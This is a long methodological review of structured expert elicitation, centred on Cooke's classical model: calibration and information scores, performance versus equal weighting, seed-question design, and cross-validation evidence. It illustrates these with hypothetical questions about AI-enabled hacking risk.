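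Researchers often slightly overstate this study's result by citing it as evidence that status has no relation to accuracy. The groups were small, and five to ten questions give only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy, so a modest relationship would be hard to detect. After discussion, five of the six correlations favoured the higher-status experts, though one of these was practically zero. The average correlation, weighted by group size, is about 0.18, which would account for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy and could still be chance. Reputation is thus a reasonable way to draw up a long list of candidates but a bad way to decide whose estimate to believe. Burgman and colleagues conclude that accurate experts can be identified only by testing them, which is the purpose of seed questions.

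Confidence doesn't help much in choosing experts either, since more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. In the Great Barrier Reef exercise, some individuals beat their group's average, but Hemming and colleagues could not have identified them from their credentials or demographic data.

A group average is usually a safer choice than the most eminent person available. In all but one of Burgman's workshops, the average after discussion roughly matched or beat the best-regarded member, who was slightly ahead in the other. Hanea and colleagues report that 5 to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable average, and that the usual practical advice is 4 to 10, plus a few extra in case some drop out. With fewer than five experts, one odd answer can change the result a lot.

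The returns diminish because experts share training and sources, and so make some of the same mistakes. If every expert's errors have the same spread s, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r, the error of an average of n experts has spread

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

When experts' errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, five experts reduce the spread to 66% of a single expert's, twelve reduce it to 60%, and no number can reduce it below 55%. If the organiser can find five people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1, they reduce it to 53%. Five experts with different backgrounds can therefore do better than fifty similar ones.

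Hanea and colleagues recommend variety in specialism, age, experience and gender as a stand-in for variety in thinking, though nobody knows how much is enough. A panel on the hacking question might include a penetration tester, a network administrator, someone who teaches beginners and someone who investigates real break-ins. But very different experts can produce a combined range too wide to be useful. With too little variety, experts can give near-identical estimates based on the same report, which amounts to counting one piece of evidence several times.

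Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI because the people who know a model best often work for its developer. Hanea and colleagues advise that the analyst and the facilitator, who runs the discussion, should be neutral about the outcome, but neutrality may be impossible for panel members. Burgman and colleagues mention that conflicts of interest can affect experts' judgments but did not measure by how much. An organiser can have members declare jobs, shares and funding, and calculate the result with and without those who have a stake. If every employee's risk estimate falls below every outsider's, the organiser cannot tell from the gap alone whether the employees know something the outsiders do not or want the model released.

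### Briefing, training and written reasons

Before giving estimates, the experts need the same definitions, background evidence and baseline figures. This briefing can be short. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of how land use affects African wildlife and plants, the organisers held a one-hour online meeting with each group of specialists, then sent them a recording, written instructions and a spreadsheet. They also presented draft categories of species at the meeting and in many cases revised them after the experts objected, which is a good reason to hold the briefing before the questions are final.

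Suppose the briefing says that 8 of 100 graduates broke into the test network without AI, and an expert estimates that 5 will do so with the model. She may have a good argument, such as that the model's confident mistakes mislead beginners. Or she may have ignored the baseline, or given the increase when the organiser wanted the total. The organiser should ask her which it was, and should do the same with anyone whose answer looks surprisingly high.

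Training usually consists of a few practice questions in the same format as the real ones, followed by the correct answers. Some organisers use questions from the experts' own field, while others prefer neutral topics such as sport or weather to avoid technical arguments. Hanea and colleagues suggest using both. They concede that training is supported by good practice rather than formal studies, apart from some work with undergraduates. An hour of practice will at least show who has misunderstood the format. An expert whose practice ranges mostly miss the correct answers, and who then gives equally narrow ranges on the real questions, has not learned from the feedback.

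Too many questions can also tire experts, who may then answer carelessly or drop out. Hanea and colleagues report a suggestion of about 20 questions a day but know of no study that measured the effect of asking more. If an expert's ranges become more uniform towards the end of a long questionnaire, fatigue is a likely cause.

Experts should give their first estimates privately, to limit group pressure, with a few sentences of reasons for each. The reasons show the decision maker what evidence the estimates rest on, and the group can examine them in the discussion round of the IDEA protocol. A useful reason for the hacking question might be that beginners usually get stuck after gaining a first foothold, and that the model solved that step in 7 of 10 tests. Other experts can check that claim or dispute its relevance, which they can't do if someone writes only "Based on my experience" beside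 all 20 answers.

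## Testing experts on known answers and weighting them

After the experts give their private estimates, the organiser must decide how much to weight each expert. The classical model bases these weights on the seed questions, for which every expert provides 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins: up to the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above that. If her probabilities are right, the true value falls in these bins with probabilities

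p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how many of the N true values fell in each bin and divides by N, which gives the observed shares s. The distance between the two sets of numbers is

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p), summed over the four bins

I(s, p) is zero when s equals p and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large the gap tends to be by chance. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability under those assumptions of a gap at least as large as the one observed. A score near zero means that an expert whose probabilities were right would rarely show a gap this large by chance.

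Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four bins. Then

I(s, p) = 2 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.044

so the statistic is 20 × 0.044 ≈ 0.89 and the calibration score is about 0.83. Expert B's true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3. Her statistic is 15.0 and her score about 0.002. Six of her ten ranges missed, which would happen to a well-calibrated expert about once in 7,000 tests.

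Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because ten answers cannot split into the ideal 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. A perfect score of 1 requires at least twenty questions. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges all contain the truth, with five true values above the medians and five below, scores only 0.55. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts give the same answers except for four medians. The expert who gets those four exactly right scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the bin below the median. Differences between two fairly high scores therefore mean very little.

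The score also ignores how far the true value falls outside the expert's range, so a value just above the range counts the same as one a thousand times higher. With ten questions, the chi-square curve is also only a rough approximation. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) proposes a test that does not need the approximation. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compares the chi-square test with four alternatives.

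### The information score

To measure how concentrated an expert's answers are, the analyst first turns her quantiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. The two outer bins need end points. The analyst takes the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends that interval by 10% of its length at each end. The background distribution is flat over this whole range. If each bin takes up a share r of the range, the expert's information on that question is

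Σ p ln(p/r), summed over the four bins

and her information score is the average over all the seed questions.

For a percentage, which can range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. Halving the width roughly doubles the score here, which agrees with the rule of thumb in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*. But the score also depends on how the expert spreads probability within the range. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75. Her 90% range is three times as wide as the range from 40 to 60, yet she also scores about 1.15, because she put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

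Because the range depends on every expert's answers, one extreme estimate affects all the scores. If the quantity weren't a percentage and a colleague's answer stretched the range to 1,000, the scores of 0.55 and 1.15 would become about 2.7 and 3.3. Both experts would look well informed, and the narrower one would lose most of her relative advantage. For the same reason, analysts can't compare information scores between studies. When the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually use a logarithmic scale.

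### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

provided that her calibration score reaches a cut-off, written α. Below the cut-off her weight is zero. If A has an information score of 0.8 and B has 2.0, the calculation without a cut-off looks like this:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
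| 2N × I(s, p) | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.0036 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

A cut-off of 0.05 would remove B and give A all the weight.

Analysts usually use the seed questions to choose the cut-off, though they could set it at 0.05. The software first combines all the experts, then all except the one with the lowest calibration score, and so on until only the best-calibrated expert is left. It scores each combination on the seed questions for calibration and information, as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest product of the two scores. Because the same questions set the weights and select the combination, its score on them probably overstates its performance. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection. A fair comparison with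 equal weighting needs questions that the analyst has held back.

The procedure often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, it gave all the weight to one expert. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated panels of eight experts and found that the procedure put nearly all the weight on one or two of them. The resulting combinations predicted the answers to new questions little or no better than equal weighting did. With no cut-off, the error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weighting. The experts were simulated, but the result is a good reason to calculate the answer both with and without a cut-off.

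Weights also depend on how experts perform relative to each other, so a poor expert can dominate a panel of worse ones. In a study of political violence that Calleo re-examined, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the optimised combination still put 98% of the weight on one of them. Hanea and Nane think equal weighting is usually a much better choice when everyone has done badly.

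An expert with zero weight may still affect the result, because her quantiles help set the range over which the analyst spreads everyone's distributions. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one zero-weight expert from the panel cut the calibration score of the panel's combined judgment from 0.7 to 0.3.

The weights so far are global weights, the same for every question. Item weights use the expert's information on the particular question instead of her average. If she spreads her quantiles widely on a question she knows little about, she has less influence on that question but keeps her influence on the others. Item weights are attractive if experts can recognize which questions they know little about. In the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane re-ran, item weights produced a higher combined score than global weights in 41%, so neither is clearly the better default.

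### Why calibration dominates

B's distributions were much more concentrated than A's, but this hardly helped her. She would need an information score of about 366 to match A's product. Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81 among 322 experts in studies from before 2006. Even if B had the highest of these scores and A the lowest, A would still get 97% of the weight.

Information scores matter mainly between experts with similar calibration, because calibration scores vary much more. Within a single study, according to Colson and Cooke, information scores typically vary by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude. Halving the distances between an expert's quantiles adds roughly 0.6 to her information score, whatever it was before, whereas a few more misses can divide her calibration score by a hundred.

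Cooke intended this because, if information counted for more, an expert could gain weight by giving very narrow ranges that were usually wrong. However, the weights can depend on one or two answers. If two of B's six misses, one on each side, had fallen just inside her ranges, her counts would have been 2, 3, 3 and 2. Her calibration score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.0018, her weight would have been 23% instead of 0.5%, and a cut-off of 0.05 would no longer have removed her. Hanea and Nane advise analysts not to give much importance to fine differences in calibration, but the formula uses those differences directly to set the weights.

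### Whether honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if an expert gets her best expected score by stating what she really believes. Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is simply the probability she gave to whatever happens, and she believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she states a probability x, her expected score is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

which is highest when x = 1. She should therefore claim to be certain of rain.

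*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the proof that the classical model's rule is proper in the long run. An expert who states her true quantiles expects the answers to fall in the four bins in the proportions p. With enough independent questions, her calibration score is then about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about one half. If she states other quantiles, she expects different proportions. As the number of questions grows, the observed shares settle near those proportions, I(s, p) settles near a fixed positive number, and 2N × I(s, p) grows without limit, so her calibration score shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the factor multiplying the calibration score stays between two fixed positive values, so it cannot offset the fall in that score. The formula for the information score sets no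 such upper limit, though none of the 322 experts mentioned above scored more than 3.81. The proof holds for any positive cut-off, so the analyst is free to choose the one that gives the best combination.

The long run may require many questions, though. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time should expect shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Expert A had these shares and earned the top score on ten questions. The same shares would score 0.03 on 100 questions and 0.0005 on 200. In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent questions, experts whose ranges were 80% of the correct width scored below 0.05 only 23% of the time. An expert who wanted more influence could probably narrow her ranges a little without much risk, which would raise her information score. Overconfidence is a more likely cause of such ranges than a deliberate attempt to gain influence.

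Critics have objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. They are right for the ten or so questions in a typical study, and Cooke claims only that the score becomes proper as the number of questions grows. Even a rule that was proper on ten questions would guarantee only that experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. An expert can do that and still know very little, and Nane and Cooke treat rewarding honesty and rewarding quality as different aims.

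A computer could instead search for the weights that make the combination score best on the seed questions. Cooke reports that on real data these weights generally don't reflect how well the individual experts did. An expert with a good record could have no influence for reasons nobody could explain to her, and experts might skew their answers to push the result in the direction they wanted.

### Averaging distributions or quantiles

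Once it has the weights, the classical model averages the experts' distributions. If expert e has weight w and gives the density f to a value x, the combined density is

f(x) = Σ w f(x), summed over the experts

A simpler method is to average the quantiles, so that the combined median is the average of the medians. The two methods can give very different answers when experts disagree. Suppose two experts with equal weight estimate a percentage:

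| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Second expert | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Average of the quantiles | 22.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 |
| Average of the distributions | 5.9 | 34.8 | 59.5 |

The first expert gives a 1% probability that the truth lies between 25 and 40, and the second gives slightly under 2%. If we average their quantiles, that probability becomes 67.5%. The result looks like a confident forecast from a single expert, but both experts would reject it. If we average their distributions instead, the result has two peaks with very little in between, and its 90% range is almost three times as wide, so the decision maker can see that the experts disagree.

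Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler nonetheless make a case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). They show that the two methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a lower variance. This can be an advantage because averaging distributions can make the result too spread out, as Yu, Taylor and Meng also note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. If every expert is well calibrated but they disagree, the average of their distributions will be wider than it needs to be.

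Most experts are not well calibrated. Averaging their distributions gives wider ranges than averaging their quantiles, and the extra width helps to offset their overconfidence. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on 49 studies. Equal-weighted averages of quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 studies, compared with three for performance-weighted averages of distributions and two for equal-weighted ones. The quantile averages were the most informative, but their narrow ranges are no help when they are so often badly calibrated. The choice of method also affects best estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weighting improved predictions by 58% when they took the median of the combined distribution, and by 43% when they averaged the experts' medians.

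### How many seed questions

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, regardless of the number of real questions. Most of the studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used ten. Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15, if there are no more than 35 real questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. They acknowledge that both figures come from experience rather than experiments. More seed questions make the scores more reliable but take up more of the experts' time, which *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) treats as a major drawback.

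Adding more seed questions may improve accuracy only modestly. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering multiple-choice questions. Going from 5 to 50 seed questions per subject raised the panel's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.4%. This result may not carry over to human experts giving ranges, but it suggests that a short test can detect large differences in reliability.

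A longer list of seed questions helps much less if all the questions share a cause. Suppose eight questions ask for the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. If violence surges worldwide, all eight true values may be above the experts' medians, and an expert who made one understandable mistake will look as if she made eight. Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering questions with a strong common cause. About 5% should have scored below 0.05, but 14% did with 10 questions, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100, so adding more questions of the same kind made the test less fair.

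Calleo then estimated how many independent questions the seed questions in three real studies were equivalent to. The 21 questions on political violence were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism and conflict to about 13, and the 20 on oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates depend considerably on the model of the links between questions, and plausible values for political violence ran from 8 to 15. If the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones.

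The analyst can allow for this by replacing N with the smaller number and leaving the shares unchanged. If our ten questions counted as five, B's statistic would fall to 7.5 and her calibration score would rise to 0.057, just above the 0.05 cut-off. Her weight would be 13%. When Calleo re-scored 45 published studies as if every ten seed questions counted as eight, more than 5% of the weight moved in 29% of the studies. When every ten counted as five, that happened in 44%, and the expert with the most weight changed in 9%.

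The correction makes the calibration score easier to interpret, but in the simulations, combinations with corrected weights predicted new questions about as well as those with uncorrected weights, or slightly worse. The uncorrected score penalises every expert too harshly, but it still gives most of the weight to the better experts when the others are clearly worse. Organisers would probably gain more from varying the seed questions than from correcting the scores.

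### What makes a seed question relevant

Performance weighting assumes that an expert who does well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. This does not hold when the seed questions test general knowledge. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these questions do not predict how well they do in their own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly beat their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information.

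The best seed questions concern the same subject as the real questions and have answers that nobody knows yet. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the only source for the 2015 to 2018 shares is an official report due in December, the organiser could ask the experts to estimate those. The next best choices are past figures on the same subject that the experts have not seen, and future figures on a related subject. Past figures on a related subject are a last resort.

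Sometimes a subject is too new for organisers to write seed questions about it directly. One panel estimated how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, so the organisers used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. It is still unclear how well experts can apply their knowledge to a neighbouring subject. If a study covers several specialisms, the seed questions should cover all of them, or the organiser should run separate panels.

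Seed questions should ask for the same kind of judgment as the real ones, because skill at one kind may not transfer to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Like the real questions, seed questions should also make the expert weigh several uncertainties instead of testing her memory. If a seed question asks for a past figure, the facilitator should sit with the expert, in person or by video, so that she cannot look up the answer. Some organisers ask the seed questions first and give the experts feedback before the real ones. Others mix seed and real questions so that tiredness affects both equally.

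For the question about graduates breaking into a test network, an organiser could draw seed questions from trials that the company has run but not published. One could be how many of 60 beginners gained administrator rights within five days using last year's model. The trials should cover several models and several kinds of target, since otherwise one unexpectedly capable model could lead the whole panel to get every question wrong.

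Few attacks have caused a billion dollars of damage, so there are not enough known answers to use as seed questions. An expert who predicts the results of small trials well may have no special insight into rare disasters. Colson and Cooke warn that readers who doubt the relevance of the seed questions will also reject the weights. For such estimates, the organiser should at least publish the equal-weight answer next to the performance-weighted one.

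## Whether performance weighting predicts better

Performance weighting takes more work than equal weighting because it requires seed questions. The weights themselves are worth that work only if they give better answers to questions that weren't used to set them. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether they do, largely over one collection of studies.

### Testing the weights on their own questions

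*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 expert panels on subjects from crane failures to volcanoes. It scores each panel's performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the seed questions by multiplying their calibration and information scores. Performance weighting scored higher in 44 of the 45 panels. In 27 it also outscored the best single expert, and in another 15 it gave that expert all the weight.

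Performance weighting looks better than it is when it is tested on the same questions used to set the weights. Suppose eight experts are all perfectly calibrated. With enough seed questions, each expert's calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the highest of eight independent scores will average 8/9, or about 0.89. An analyst who gave the top scorer all the weight would seem to have found an exceptional expert, but on new questions that expert would average 0.5, like the other seven. Equal weighting cannot benefit from luck in this way because it ignores the scores.

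Cooke and Goossens themselves wrote that if differences between experts did not last beyond the seed questions, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting.

### Leaving out one question at a time

Robert Clemen of Duke University raised the same doubt in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He asked whether the weights encourage experts to be honest about every question, and how the method performs out of sample, meaning on questions not used to set the weights. To test out-of-sample performance, he removed one seed question, recalculated the weights from the rest, used them to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for each question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in nine of the 14 studies he tested, which he had not chosen at random, according to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert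 judgment*. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do better in nine or more of 14 studies about 21% of the time. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen had raised.

Lin and Cheng then repeated the test on more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting with 28 studies, but no significant advantage with 40. Colson and Cooke are wary of both results because some of the figures differ greatly from the published ones, and because Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against the standard software.

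Cooke's main objection is that the procedure is biased against performance weighting. When the analyst removes a question, the experts who did badly on it gain weight, and they then help to predict its answer. He illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and the analyst weights them by how likely their forecasts made the actual results. After five heads and five tails they have equal weight, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails becomes

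4/5 × 0.2 + 1/5 × 0.8 = 0.32

The same happens in reverse with each head. Over ten tosses, performance weighting therefore gets only (0.32/0.5)^10, or about 1%, of equal weighting's score.

The example does show a bias, but it uses an exact tie, which is the worst case. If the ten tosses had come up seven heads and three tails, the same procedure would have put performance weighting ahead by a factor of 1.6. Cooke's other objection is more convincing. Removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, so the predictions come from many different sets of weights, some of them unlike the set the study used.

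### Splitting the questions

Performance weighting can also be tested by dividing the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. Cooke did this with the 13 panels that had at least 16 seed questions, using each half of a panel's questions in turn to set the weights and the other half to test them. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, though the two comparisons from each panel are not independent.

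In *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance of Cooke's classical model*, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of each study's seed questions. Ten questions can be split in 2^10 − 2 = 1,022 ways, and across 62 studies this produced about 75 million predictions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of them. Because the predictions reuse the same true values, this is weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Counted by study, performance weighting did better in 45 of the 62.

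The count of 62 is still too high, because Eggstaff and his co-authors had split some large studies into parts that shared the same experts. Colson and Cooke removed these, along with studies that were also in their own newer collection. Performance weighting did better in 31 of the 40 studies that remained.

### The studies after 2006

Colson and Cooke ran a corrected version of Eggstaff's program on the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Each panel had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 seed questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, scored both combinations on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every split of that size. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training and two for testing. Their index for each study is

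average product of scores with performance weights / average product of scores with equal weights

so a value above 1 favours performance weighting. The index was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided in favour of performance weighting would occur about once in 1,000 times. The average index was 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the same questions both set and tested the weights. (These averages are geometric means, in which a doubling in one study cancels a halving in another.)

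The advantage is smaller and less certain when fewer questions go into the training set:

| Share of seed questions used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weighting led | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20 of 33 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 24 of 33 | 1.31 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |

Colson and Cooke have good reasons to prefer the 80% split, since weights based on a handful of questions are unstable and an analyst would in practice use all the questions. But they proposed this index in the same paper as the results. On the older index, which averages over splits of every size, performance weighting led in 23 of the 33.

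Results varied widely between studies. In the Great Lakes study, performance weighting scored about 15 times as high as equal weighting on the full set of 13 seed questions, but only 2% higher on questions held back. In a study of surgical procedures, it scored higher than equal weighting on the full set but less than half as high on questions held back. Colson and Cooke suggest calculating the index for each new study, since a result like the surgical one could be a reason to use equal weights. With ten seed questions the index will be rather noisy, but it is still a better guide than a score on the training questions.

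*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them. It had done better in 26 of the first 33, so it must have done better in all 16 added studies, unless some of the older results changed. The advantage depended mainly on whether the panel had at least one very well-calibrated expert. The average index was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others. The numbers of experts and seed questions mattered less.

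### Narrower ranges or better calibration

The gain in these tests came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions in the 33 studies, the performance-weighted combinations scored about twice as high on information as the equal-weighted ones, but only about 75% as high on calibration. In the 49 studies, calibration scores averaged 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting.

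Cooke and colleagues regard this loss of calibration as modest and think the extra information more than makes up for it. But a test on two questions can barely detect overconfidence. Suppose that an expert's 90% ranges for a series of percentages run from 30 to 70, and that these ranges are exactly right, with the true values following a bell curve around 50. If she cuts every range to 40 to 60 without learning anything new, her ranges will contain the truth only 59% of the time. Her scores would average:

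| | Ranges of 30 to 70 | Ranges of 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration on two questions | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Product on two questions | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Calibration on five questions | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Product on five questions | 0.28 | 0.25 |

An expert can gain by being overconfident when there are two test questions, but lose when there are five. In a study with ten seed questions, the 80% split leaves two for the test and the 50% split leaves five. The 50% split is therefore better evidence that the weights favour experts who know more, not just those who give narrow ranges. Performance weighting still led under the 50% split in 22 of the 33 studies, with an average index of 1.28. If the methods were equally good, it would lead in at least 22 studies about 4% of the time. That suggests a real advantage, but a smaller one than the headline result.

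### How close the medians come

Some decision makers need only a single figure that is close to the truth. The classical model does not weight experts by how close their medians are to the true values, so any improvement in the accuracy of the combined median is a by-product. Cooke and colleagues measured that improvement against the average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what an organiser gets by asking everyone for a best guess and averaging the answers.

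Over 570 seed questions, the baseline's error was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median and 1.46 times that of the equal-weighted distribution's median. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 65% and 46%, which are equivalent to reductions in error of 39% and 32%.

Most of the gain thus comes from averaging distributions instead of medians, which an organiser can do without any seed questions. The equal-weighted distributions had errors only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted ones (1.65 / 1.46 = 1.13). The performance-weighted median was within 10% of the truth on 94 questions, and the equal-weighted median on 81. Even this difference may overstate the benefit of performance weighting, because Cooke and colleagues seem to have measured the errors on the same questions that set the weights.

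An earlier version, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), used the same baseline for its improvements of 58% and 43%. Its 29% figure was for equal-weighted distributions, so it was not a gain from performance weighting.

One question from a panel on food poisoning shows why the baseline does so badly. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can pull an average up far, but they barely move the median of a combined distribution. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that very large errors are common in experts' single-figure forecasts, and uses simulated data to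 show that the average of such forecasts may not converge as more are added.

### Whether the differences between experts are chance

About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The large gaps between experts on the same panel might still be due to luck, since some experts will happen to get questions that suit them.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts within each panel differed only by chance. For every seed question, they dealt the experts' answers out at random to a set of imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of answers from different real people. They repeated this 1,000 times for each panel. If the real experts differed only by chance, only two or three of the 49 studies should have a real panel whose average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled panels. There were 20 such studies. The lowest scores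 were even harder to explain by chance than the highest.

This is strong evidence that most panels contain experts who are consistently better or worse than their colleagues, at least within one questionnaire. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies. An expert who was tired all day would also look consistently worse than her colleagues, though giving her less weight that day would still make sense.

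They go further and argue that anyone who thinks equal weighting is at least as good must believe that the differences between experts are due to chance. This does not follow, because performance weighting needs real differences in skill to work, but even then a plain average can beat it if the experts' errors partly cancel. For example, if one expert always guesses 10% too high and another always guesses 12% too low, the first is consistently better, but their average is only 1% too low, which is closer than either.

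### The case for equal weights

The best argument for equal weighting is that ten or fifteen questions are too few to estimate weights reliably. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. The choice of which three questions to drop could therefore determine which expert received all the weight. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, but not the weights in any particular study.

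Economists had the same difficulty combining forecasts of variables such as growth and inflation. Simple averages have often done as well as weights based on past accuracy, because errors in estimating the weights can cancel out their benefit. In Calleo's 2026 simulations of expert panels, performance weighting with the usual choice of cut-off likewise did little or no better than equal weighting on new questions. In the real studies, however, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting had the largest advantage where one expert received all the weight, with an average index of 2.0, compared with 1.4 elsewhere. This may be because the procedure tends to pick a single expert when that person really is much better than the others.

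Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, which is a reason for some caution, though the data are public. Outsiders who reanalysed them have sometimes failed to reproduce the standard software's results. Colson and Cooke regard only Eggstaff's program as properly checked, and even that had errors that affected a few cases before they corrected it.

Equal weighting also takes less work and is easier to explain to the experts. Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed took between one and three person-months, and they acknowledge that leaving out the seed questions would save some of that time. Equal-weighted combinations are usually well enough calibrated, with scores above 0.05 in 38 of their 45 panels. If a client prefers equal weights and the combination's calibration is acceptable, Cooke and Goossens see "no scientific objection" to using them.

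But nobody can know whether the calibration is acceptable without asking seed questions, so they are worth including even if every expert ends up with the same weight. If the seed questions show that equal weighting is well calibrated and no expert stands out, the organiser loses little by using it. If one or two experts are well calibrated and the rest are far off, performance weighting is the better choice, provided it also does better on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

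### Seed questions and target questions

All of these tests are limited to scoring answers to seed questions, because the true answers to most target questions, the ones the study was set up to answer, are still unknown. The questions held back for a test were written by the same people, for the same panel, as the questions that set the weights. Target questions often resemble the weight-setting questions less closely. In a Dutch study of dikes, the seed questions concerned water levels about 2 metres above the baseline, while the target questions concerned levels more than 3.5 metres above it.

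Analysts can compare the width of an expert's ranges on seed and target questions without knowing any answers. In a study of property investment, the expert who gave the widest ranges on the seed questions also gave the widest overall, and the same was true of the expert who gave the narrowest. This shows that the experts' tendency to give wide or narrow ranges carried over, but not whether their calibration did.

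That study is also one of the few in which the answers to the target questions became known. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated 16 office rent indices for Dutch cities as seed questions and the rents of 15 properties their firm managed as target questions. A year later Cooke and Goossens obtained the actual rents. Over all 31 questions, the performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.82 and the equal-weighted one 0.005, though the equal-weighted medians were slightly closer to the true values. This was not a clean test, because the published scores count all 31 as seed questions, without a separate result for the 15 rents.

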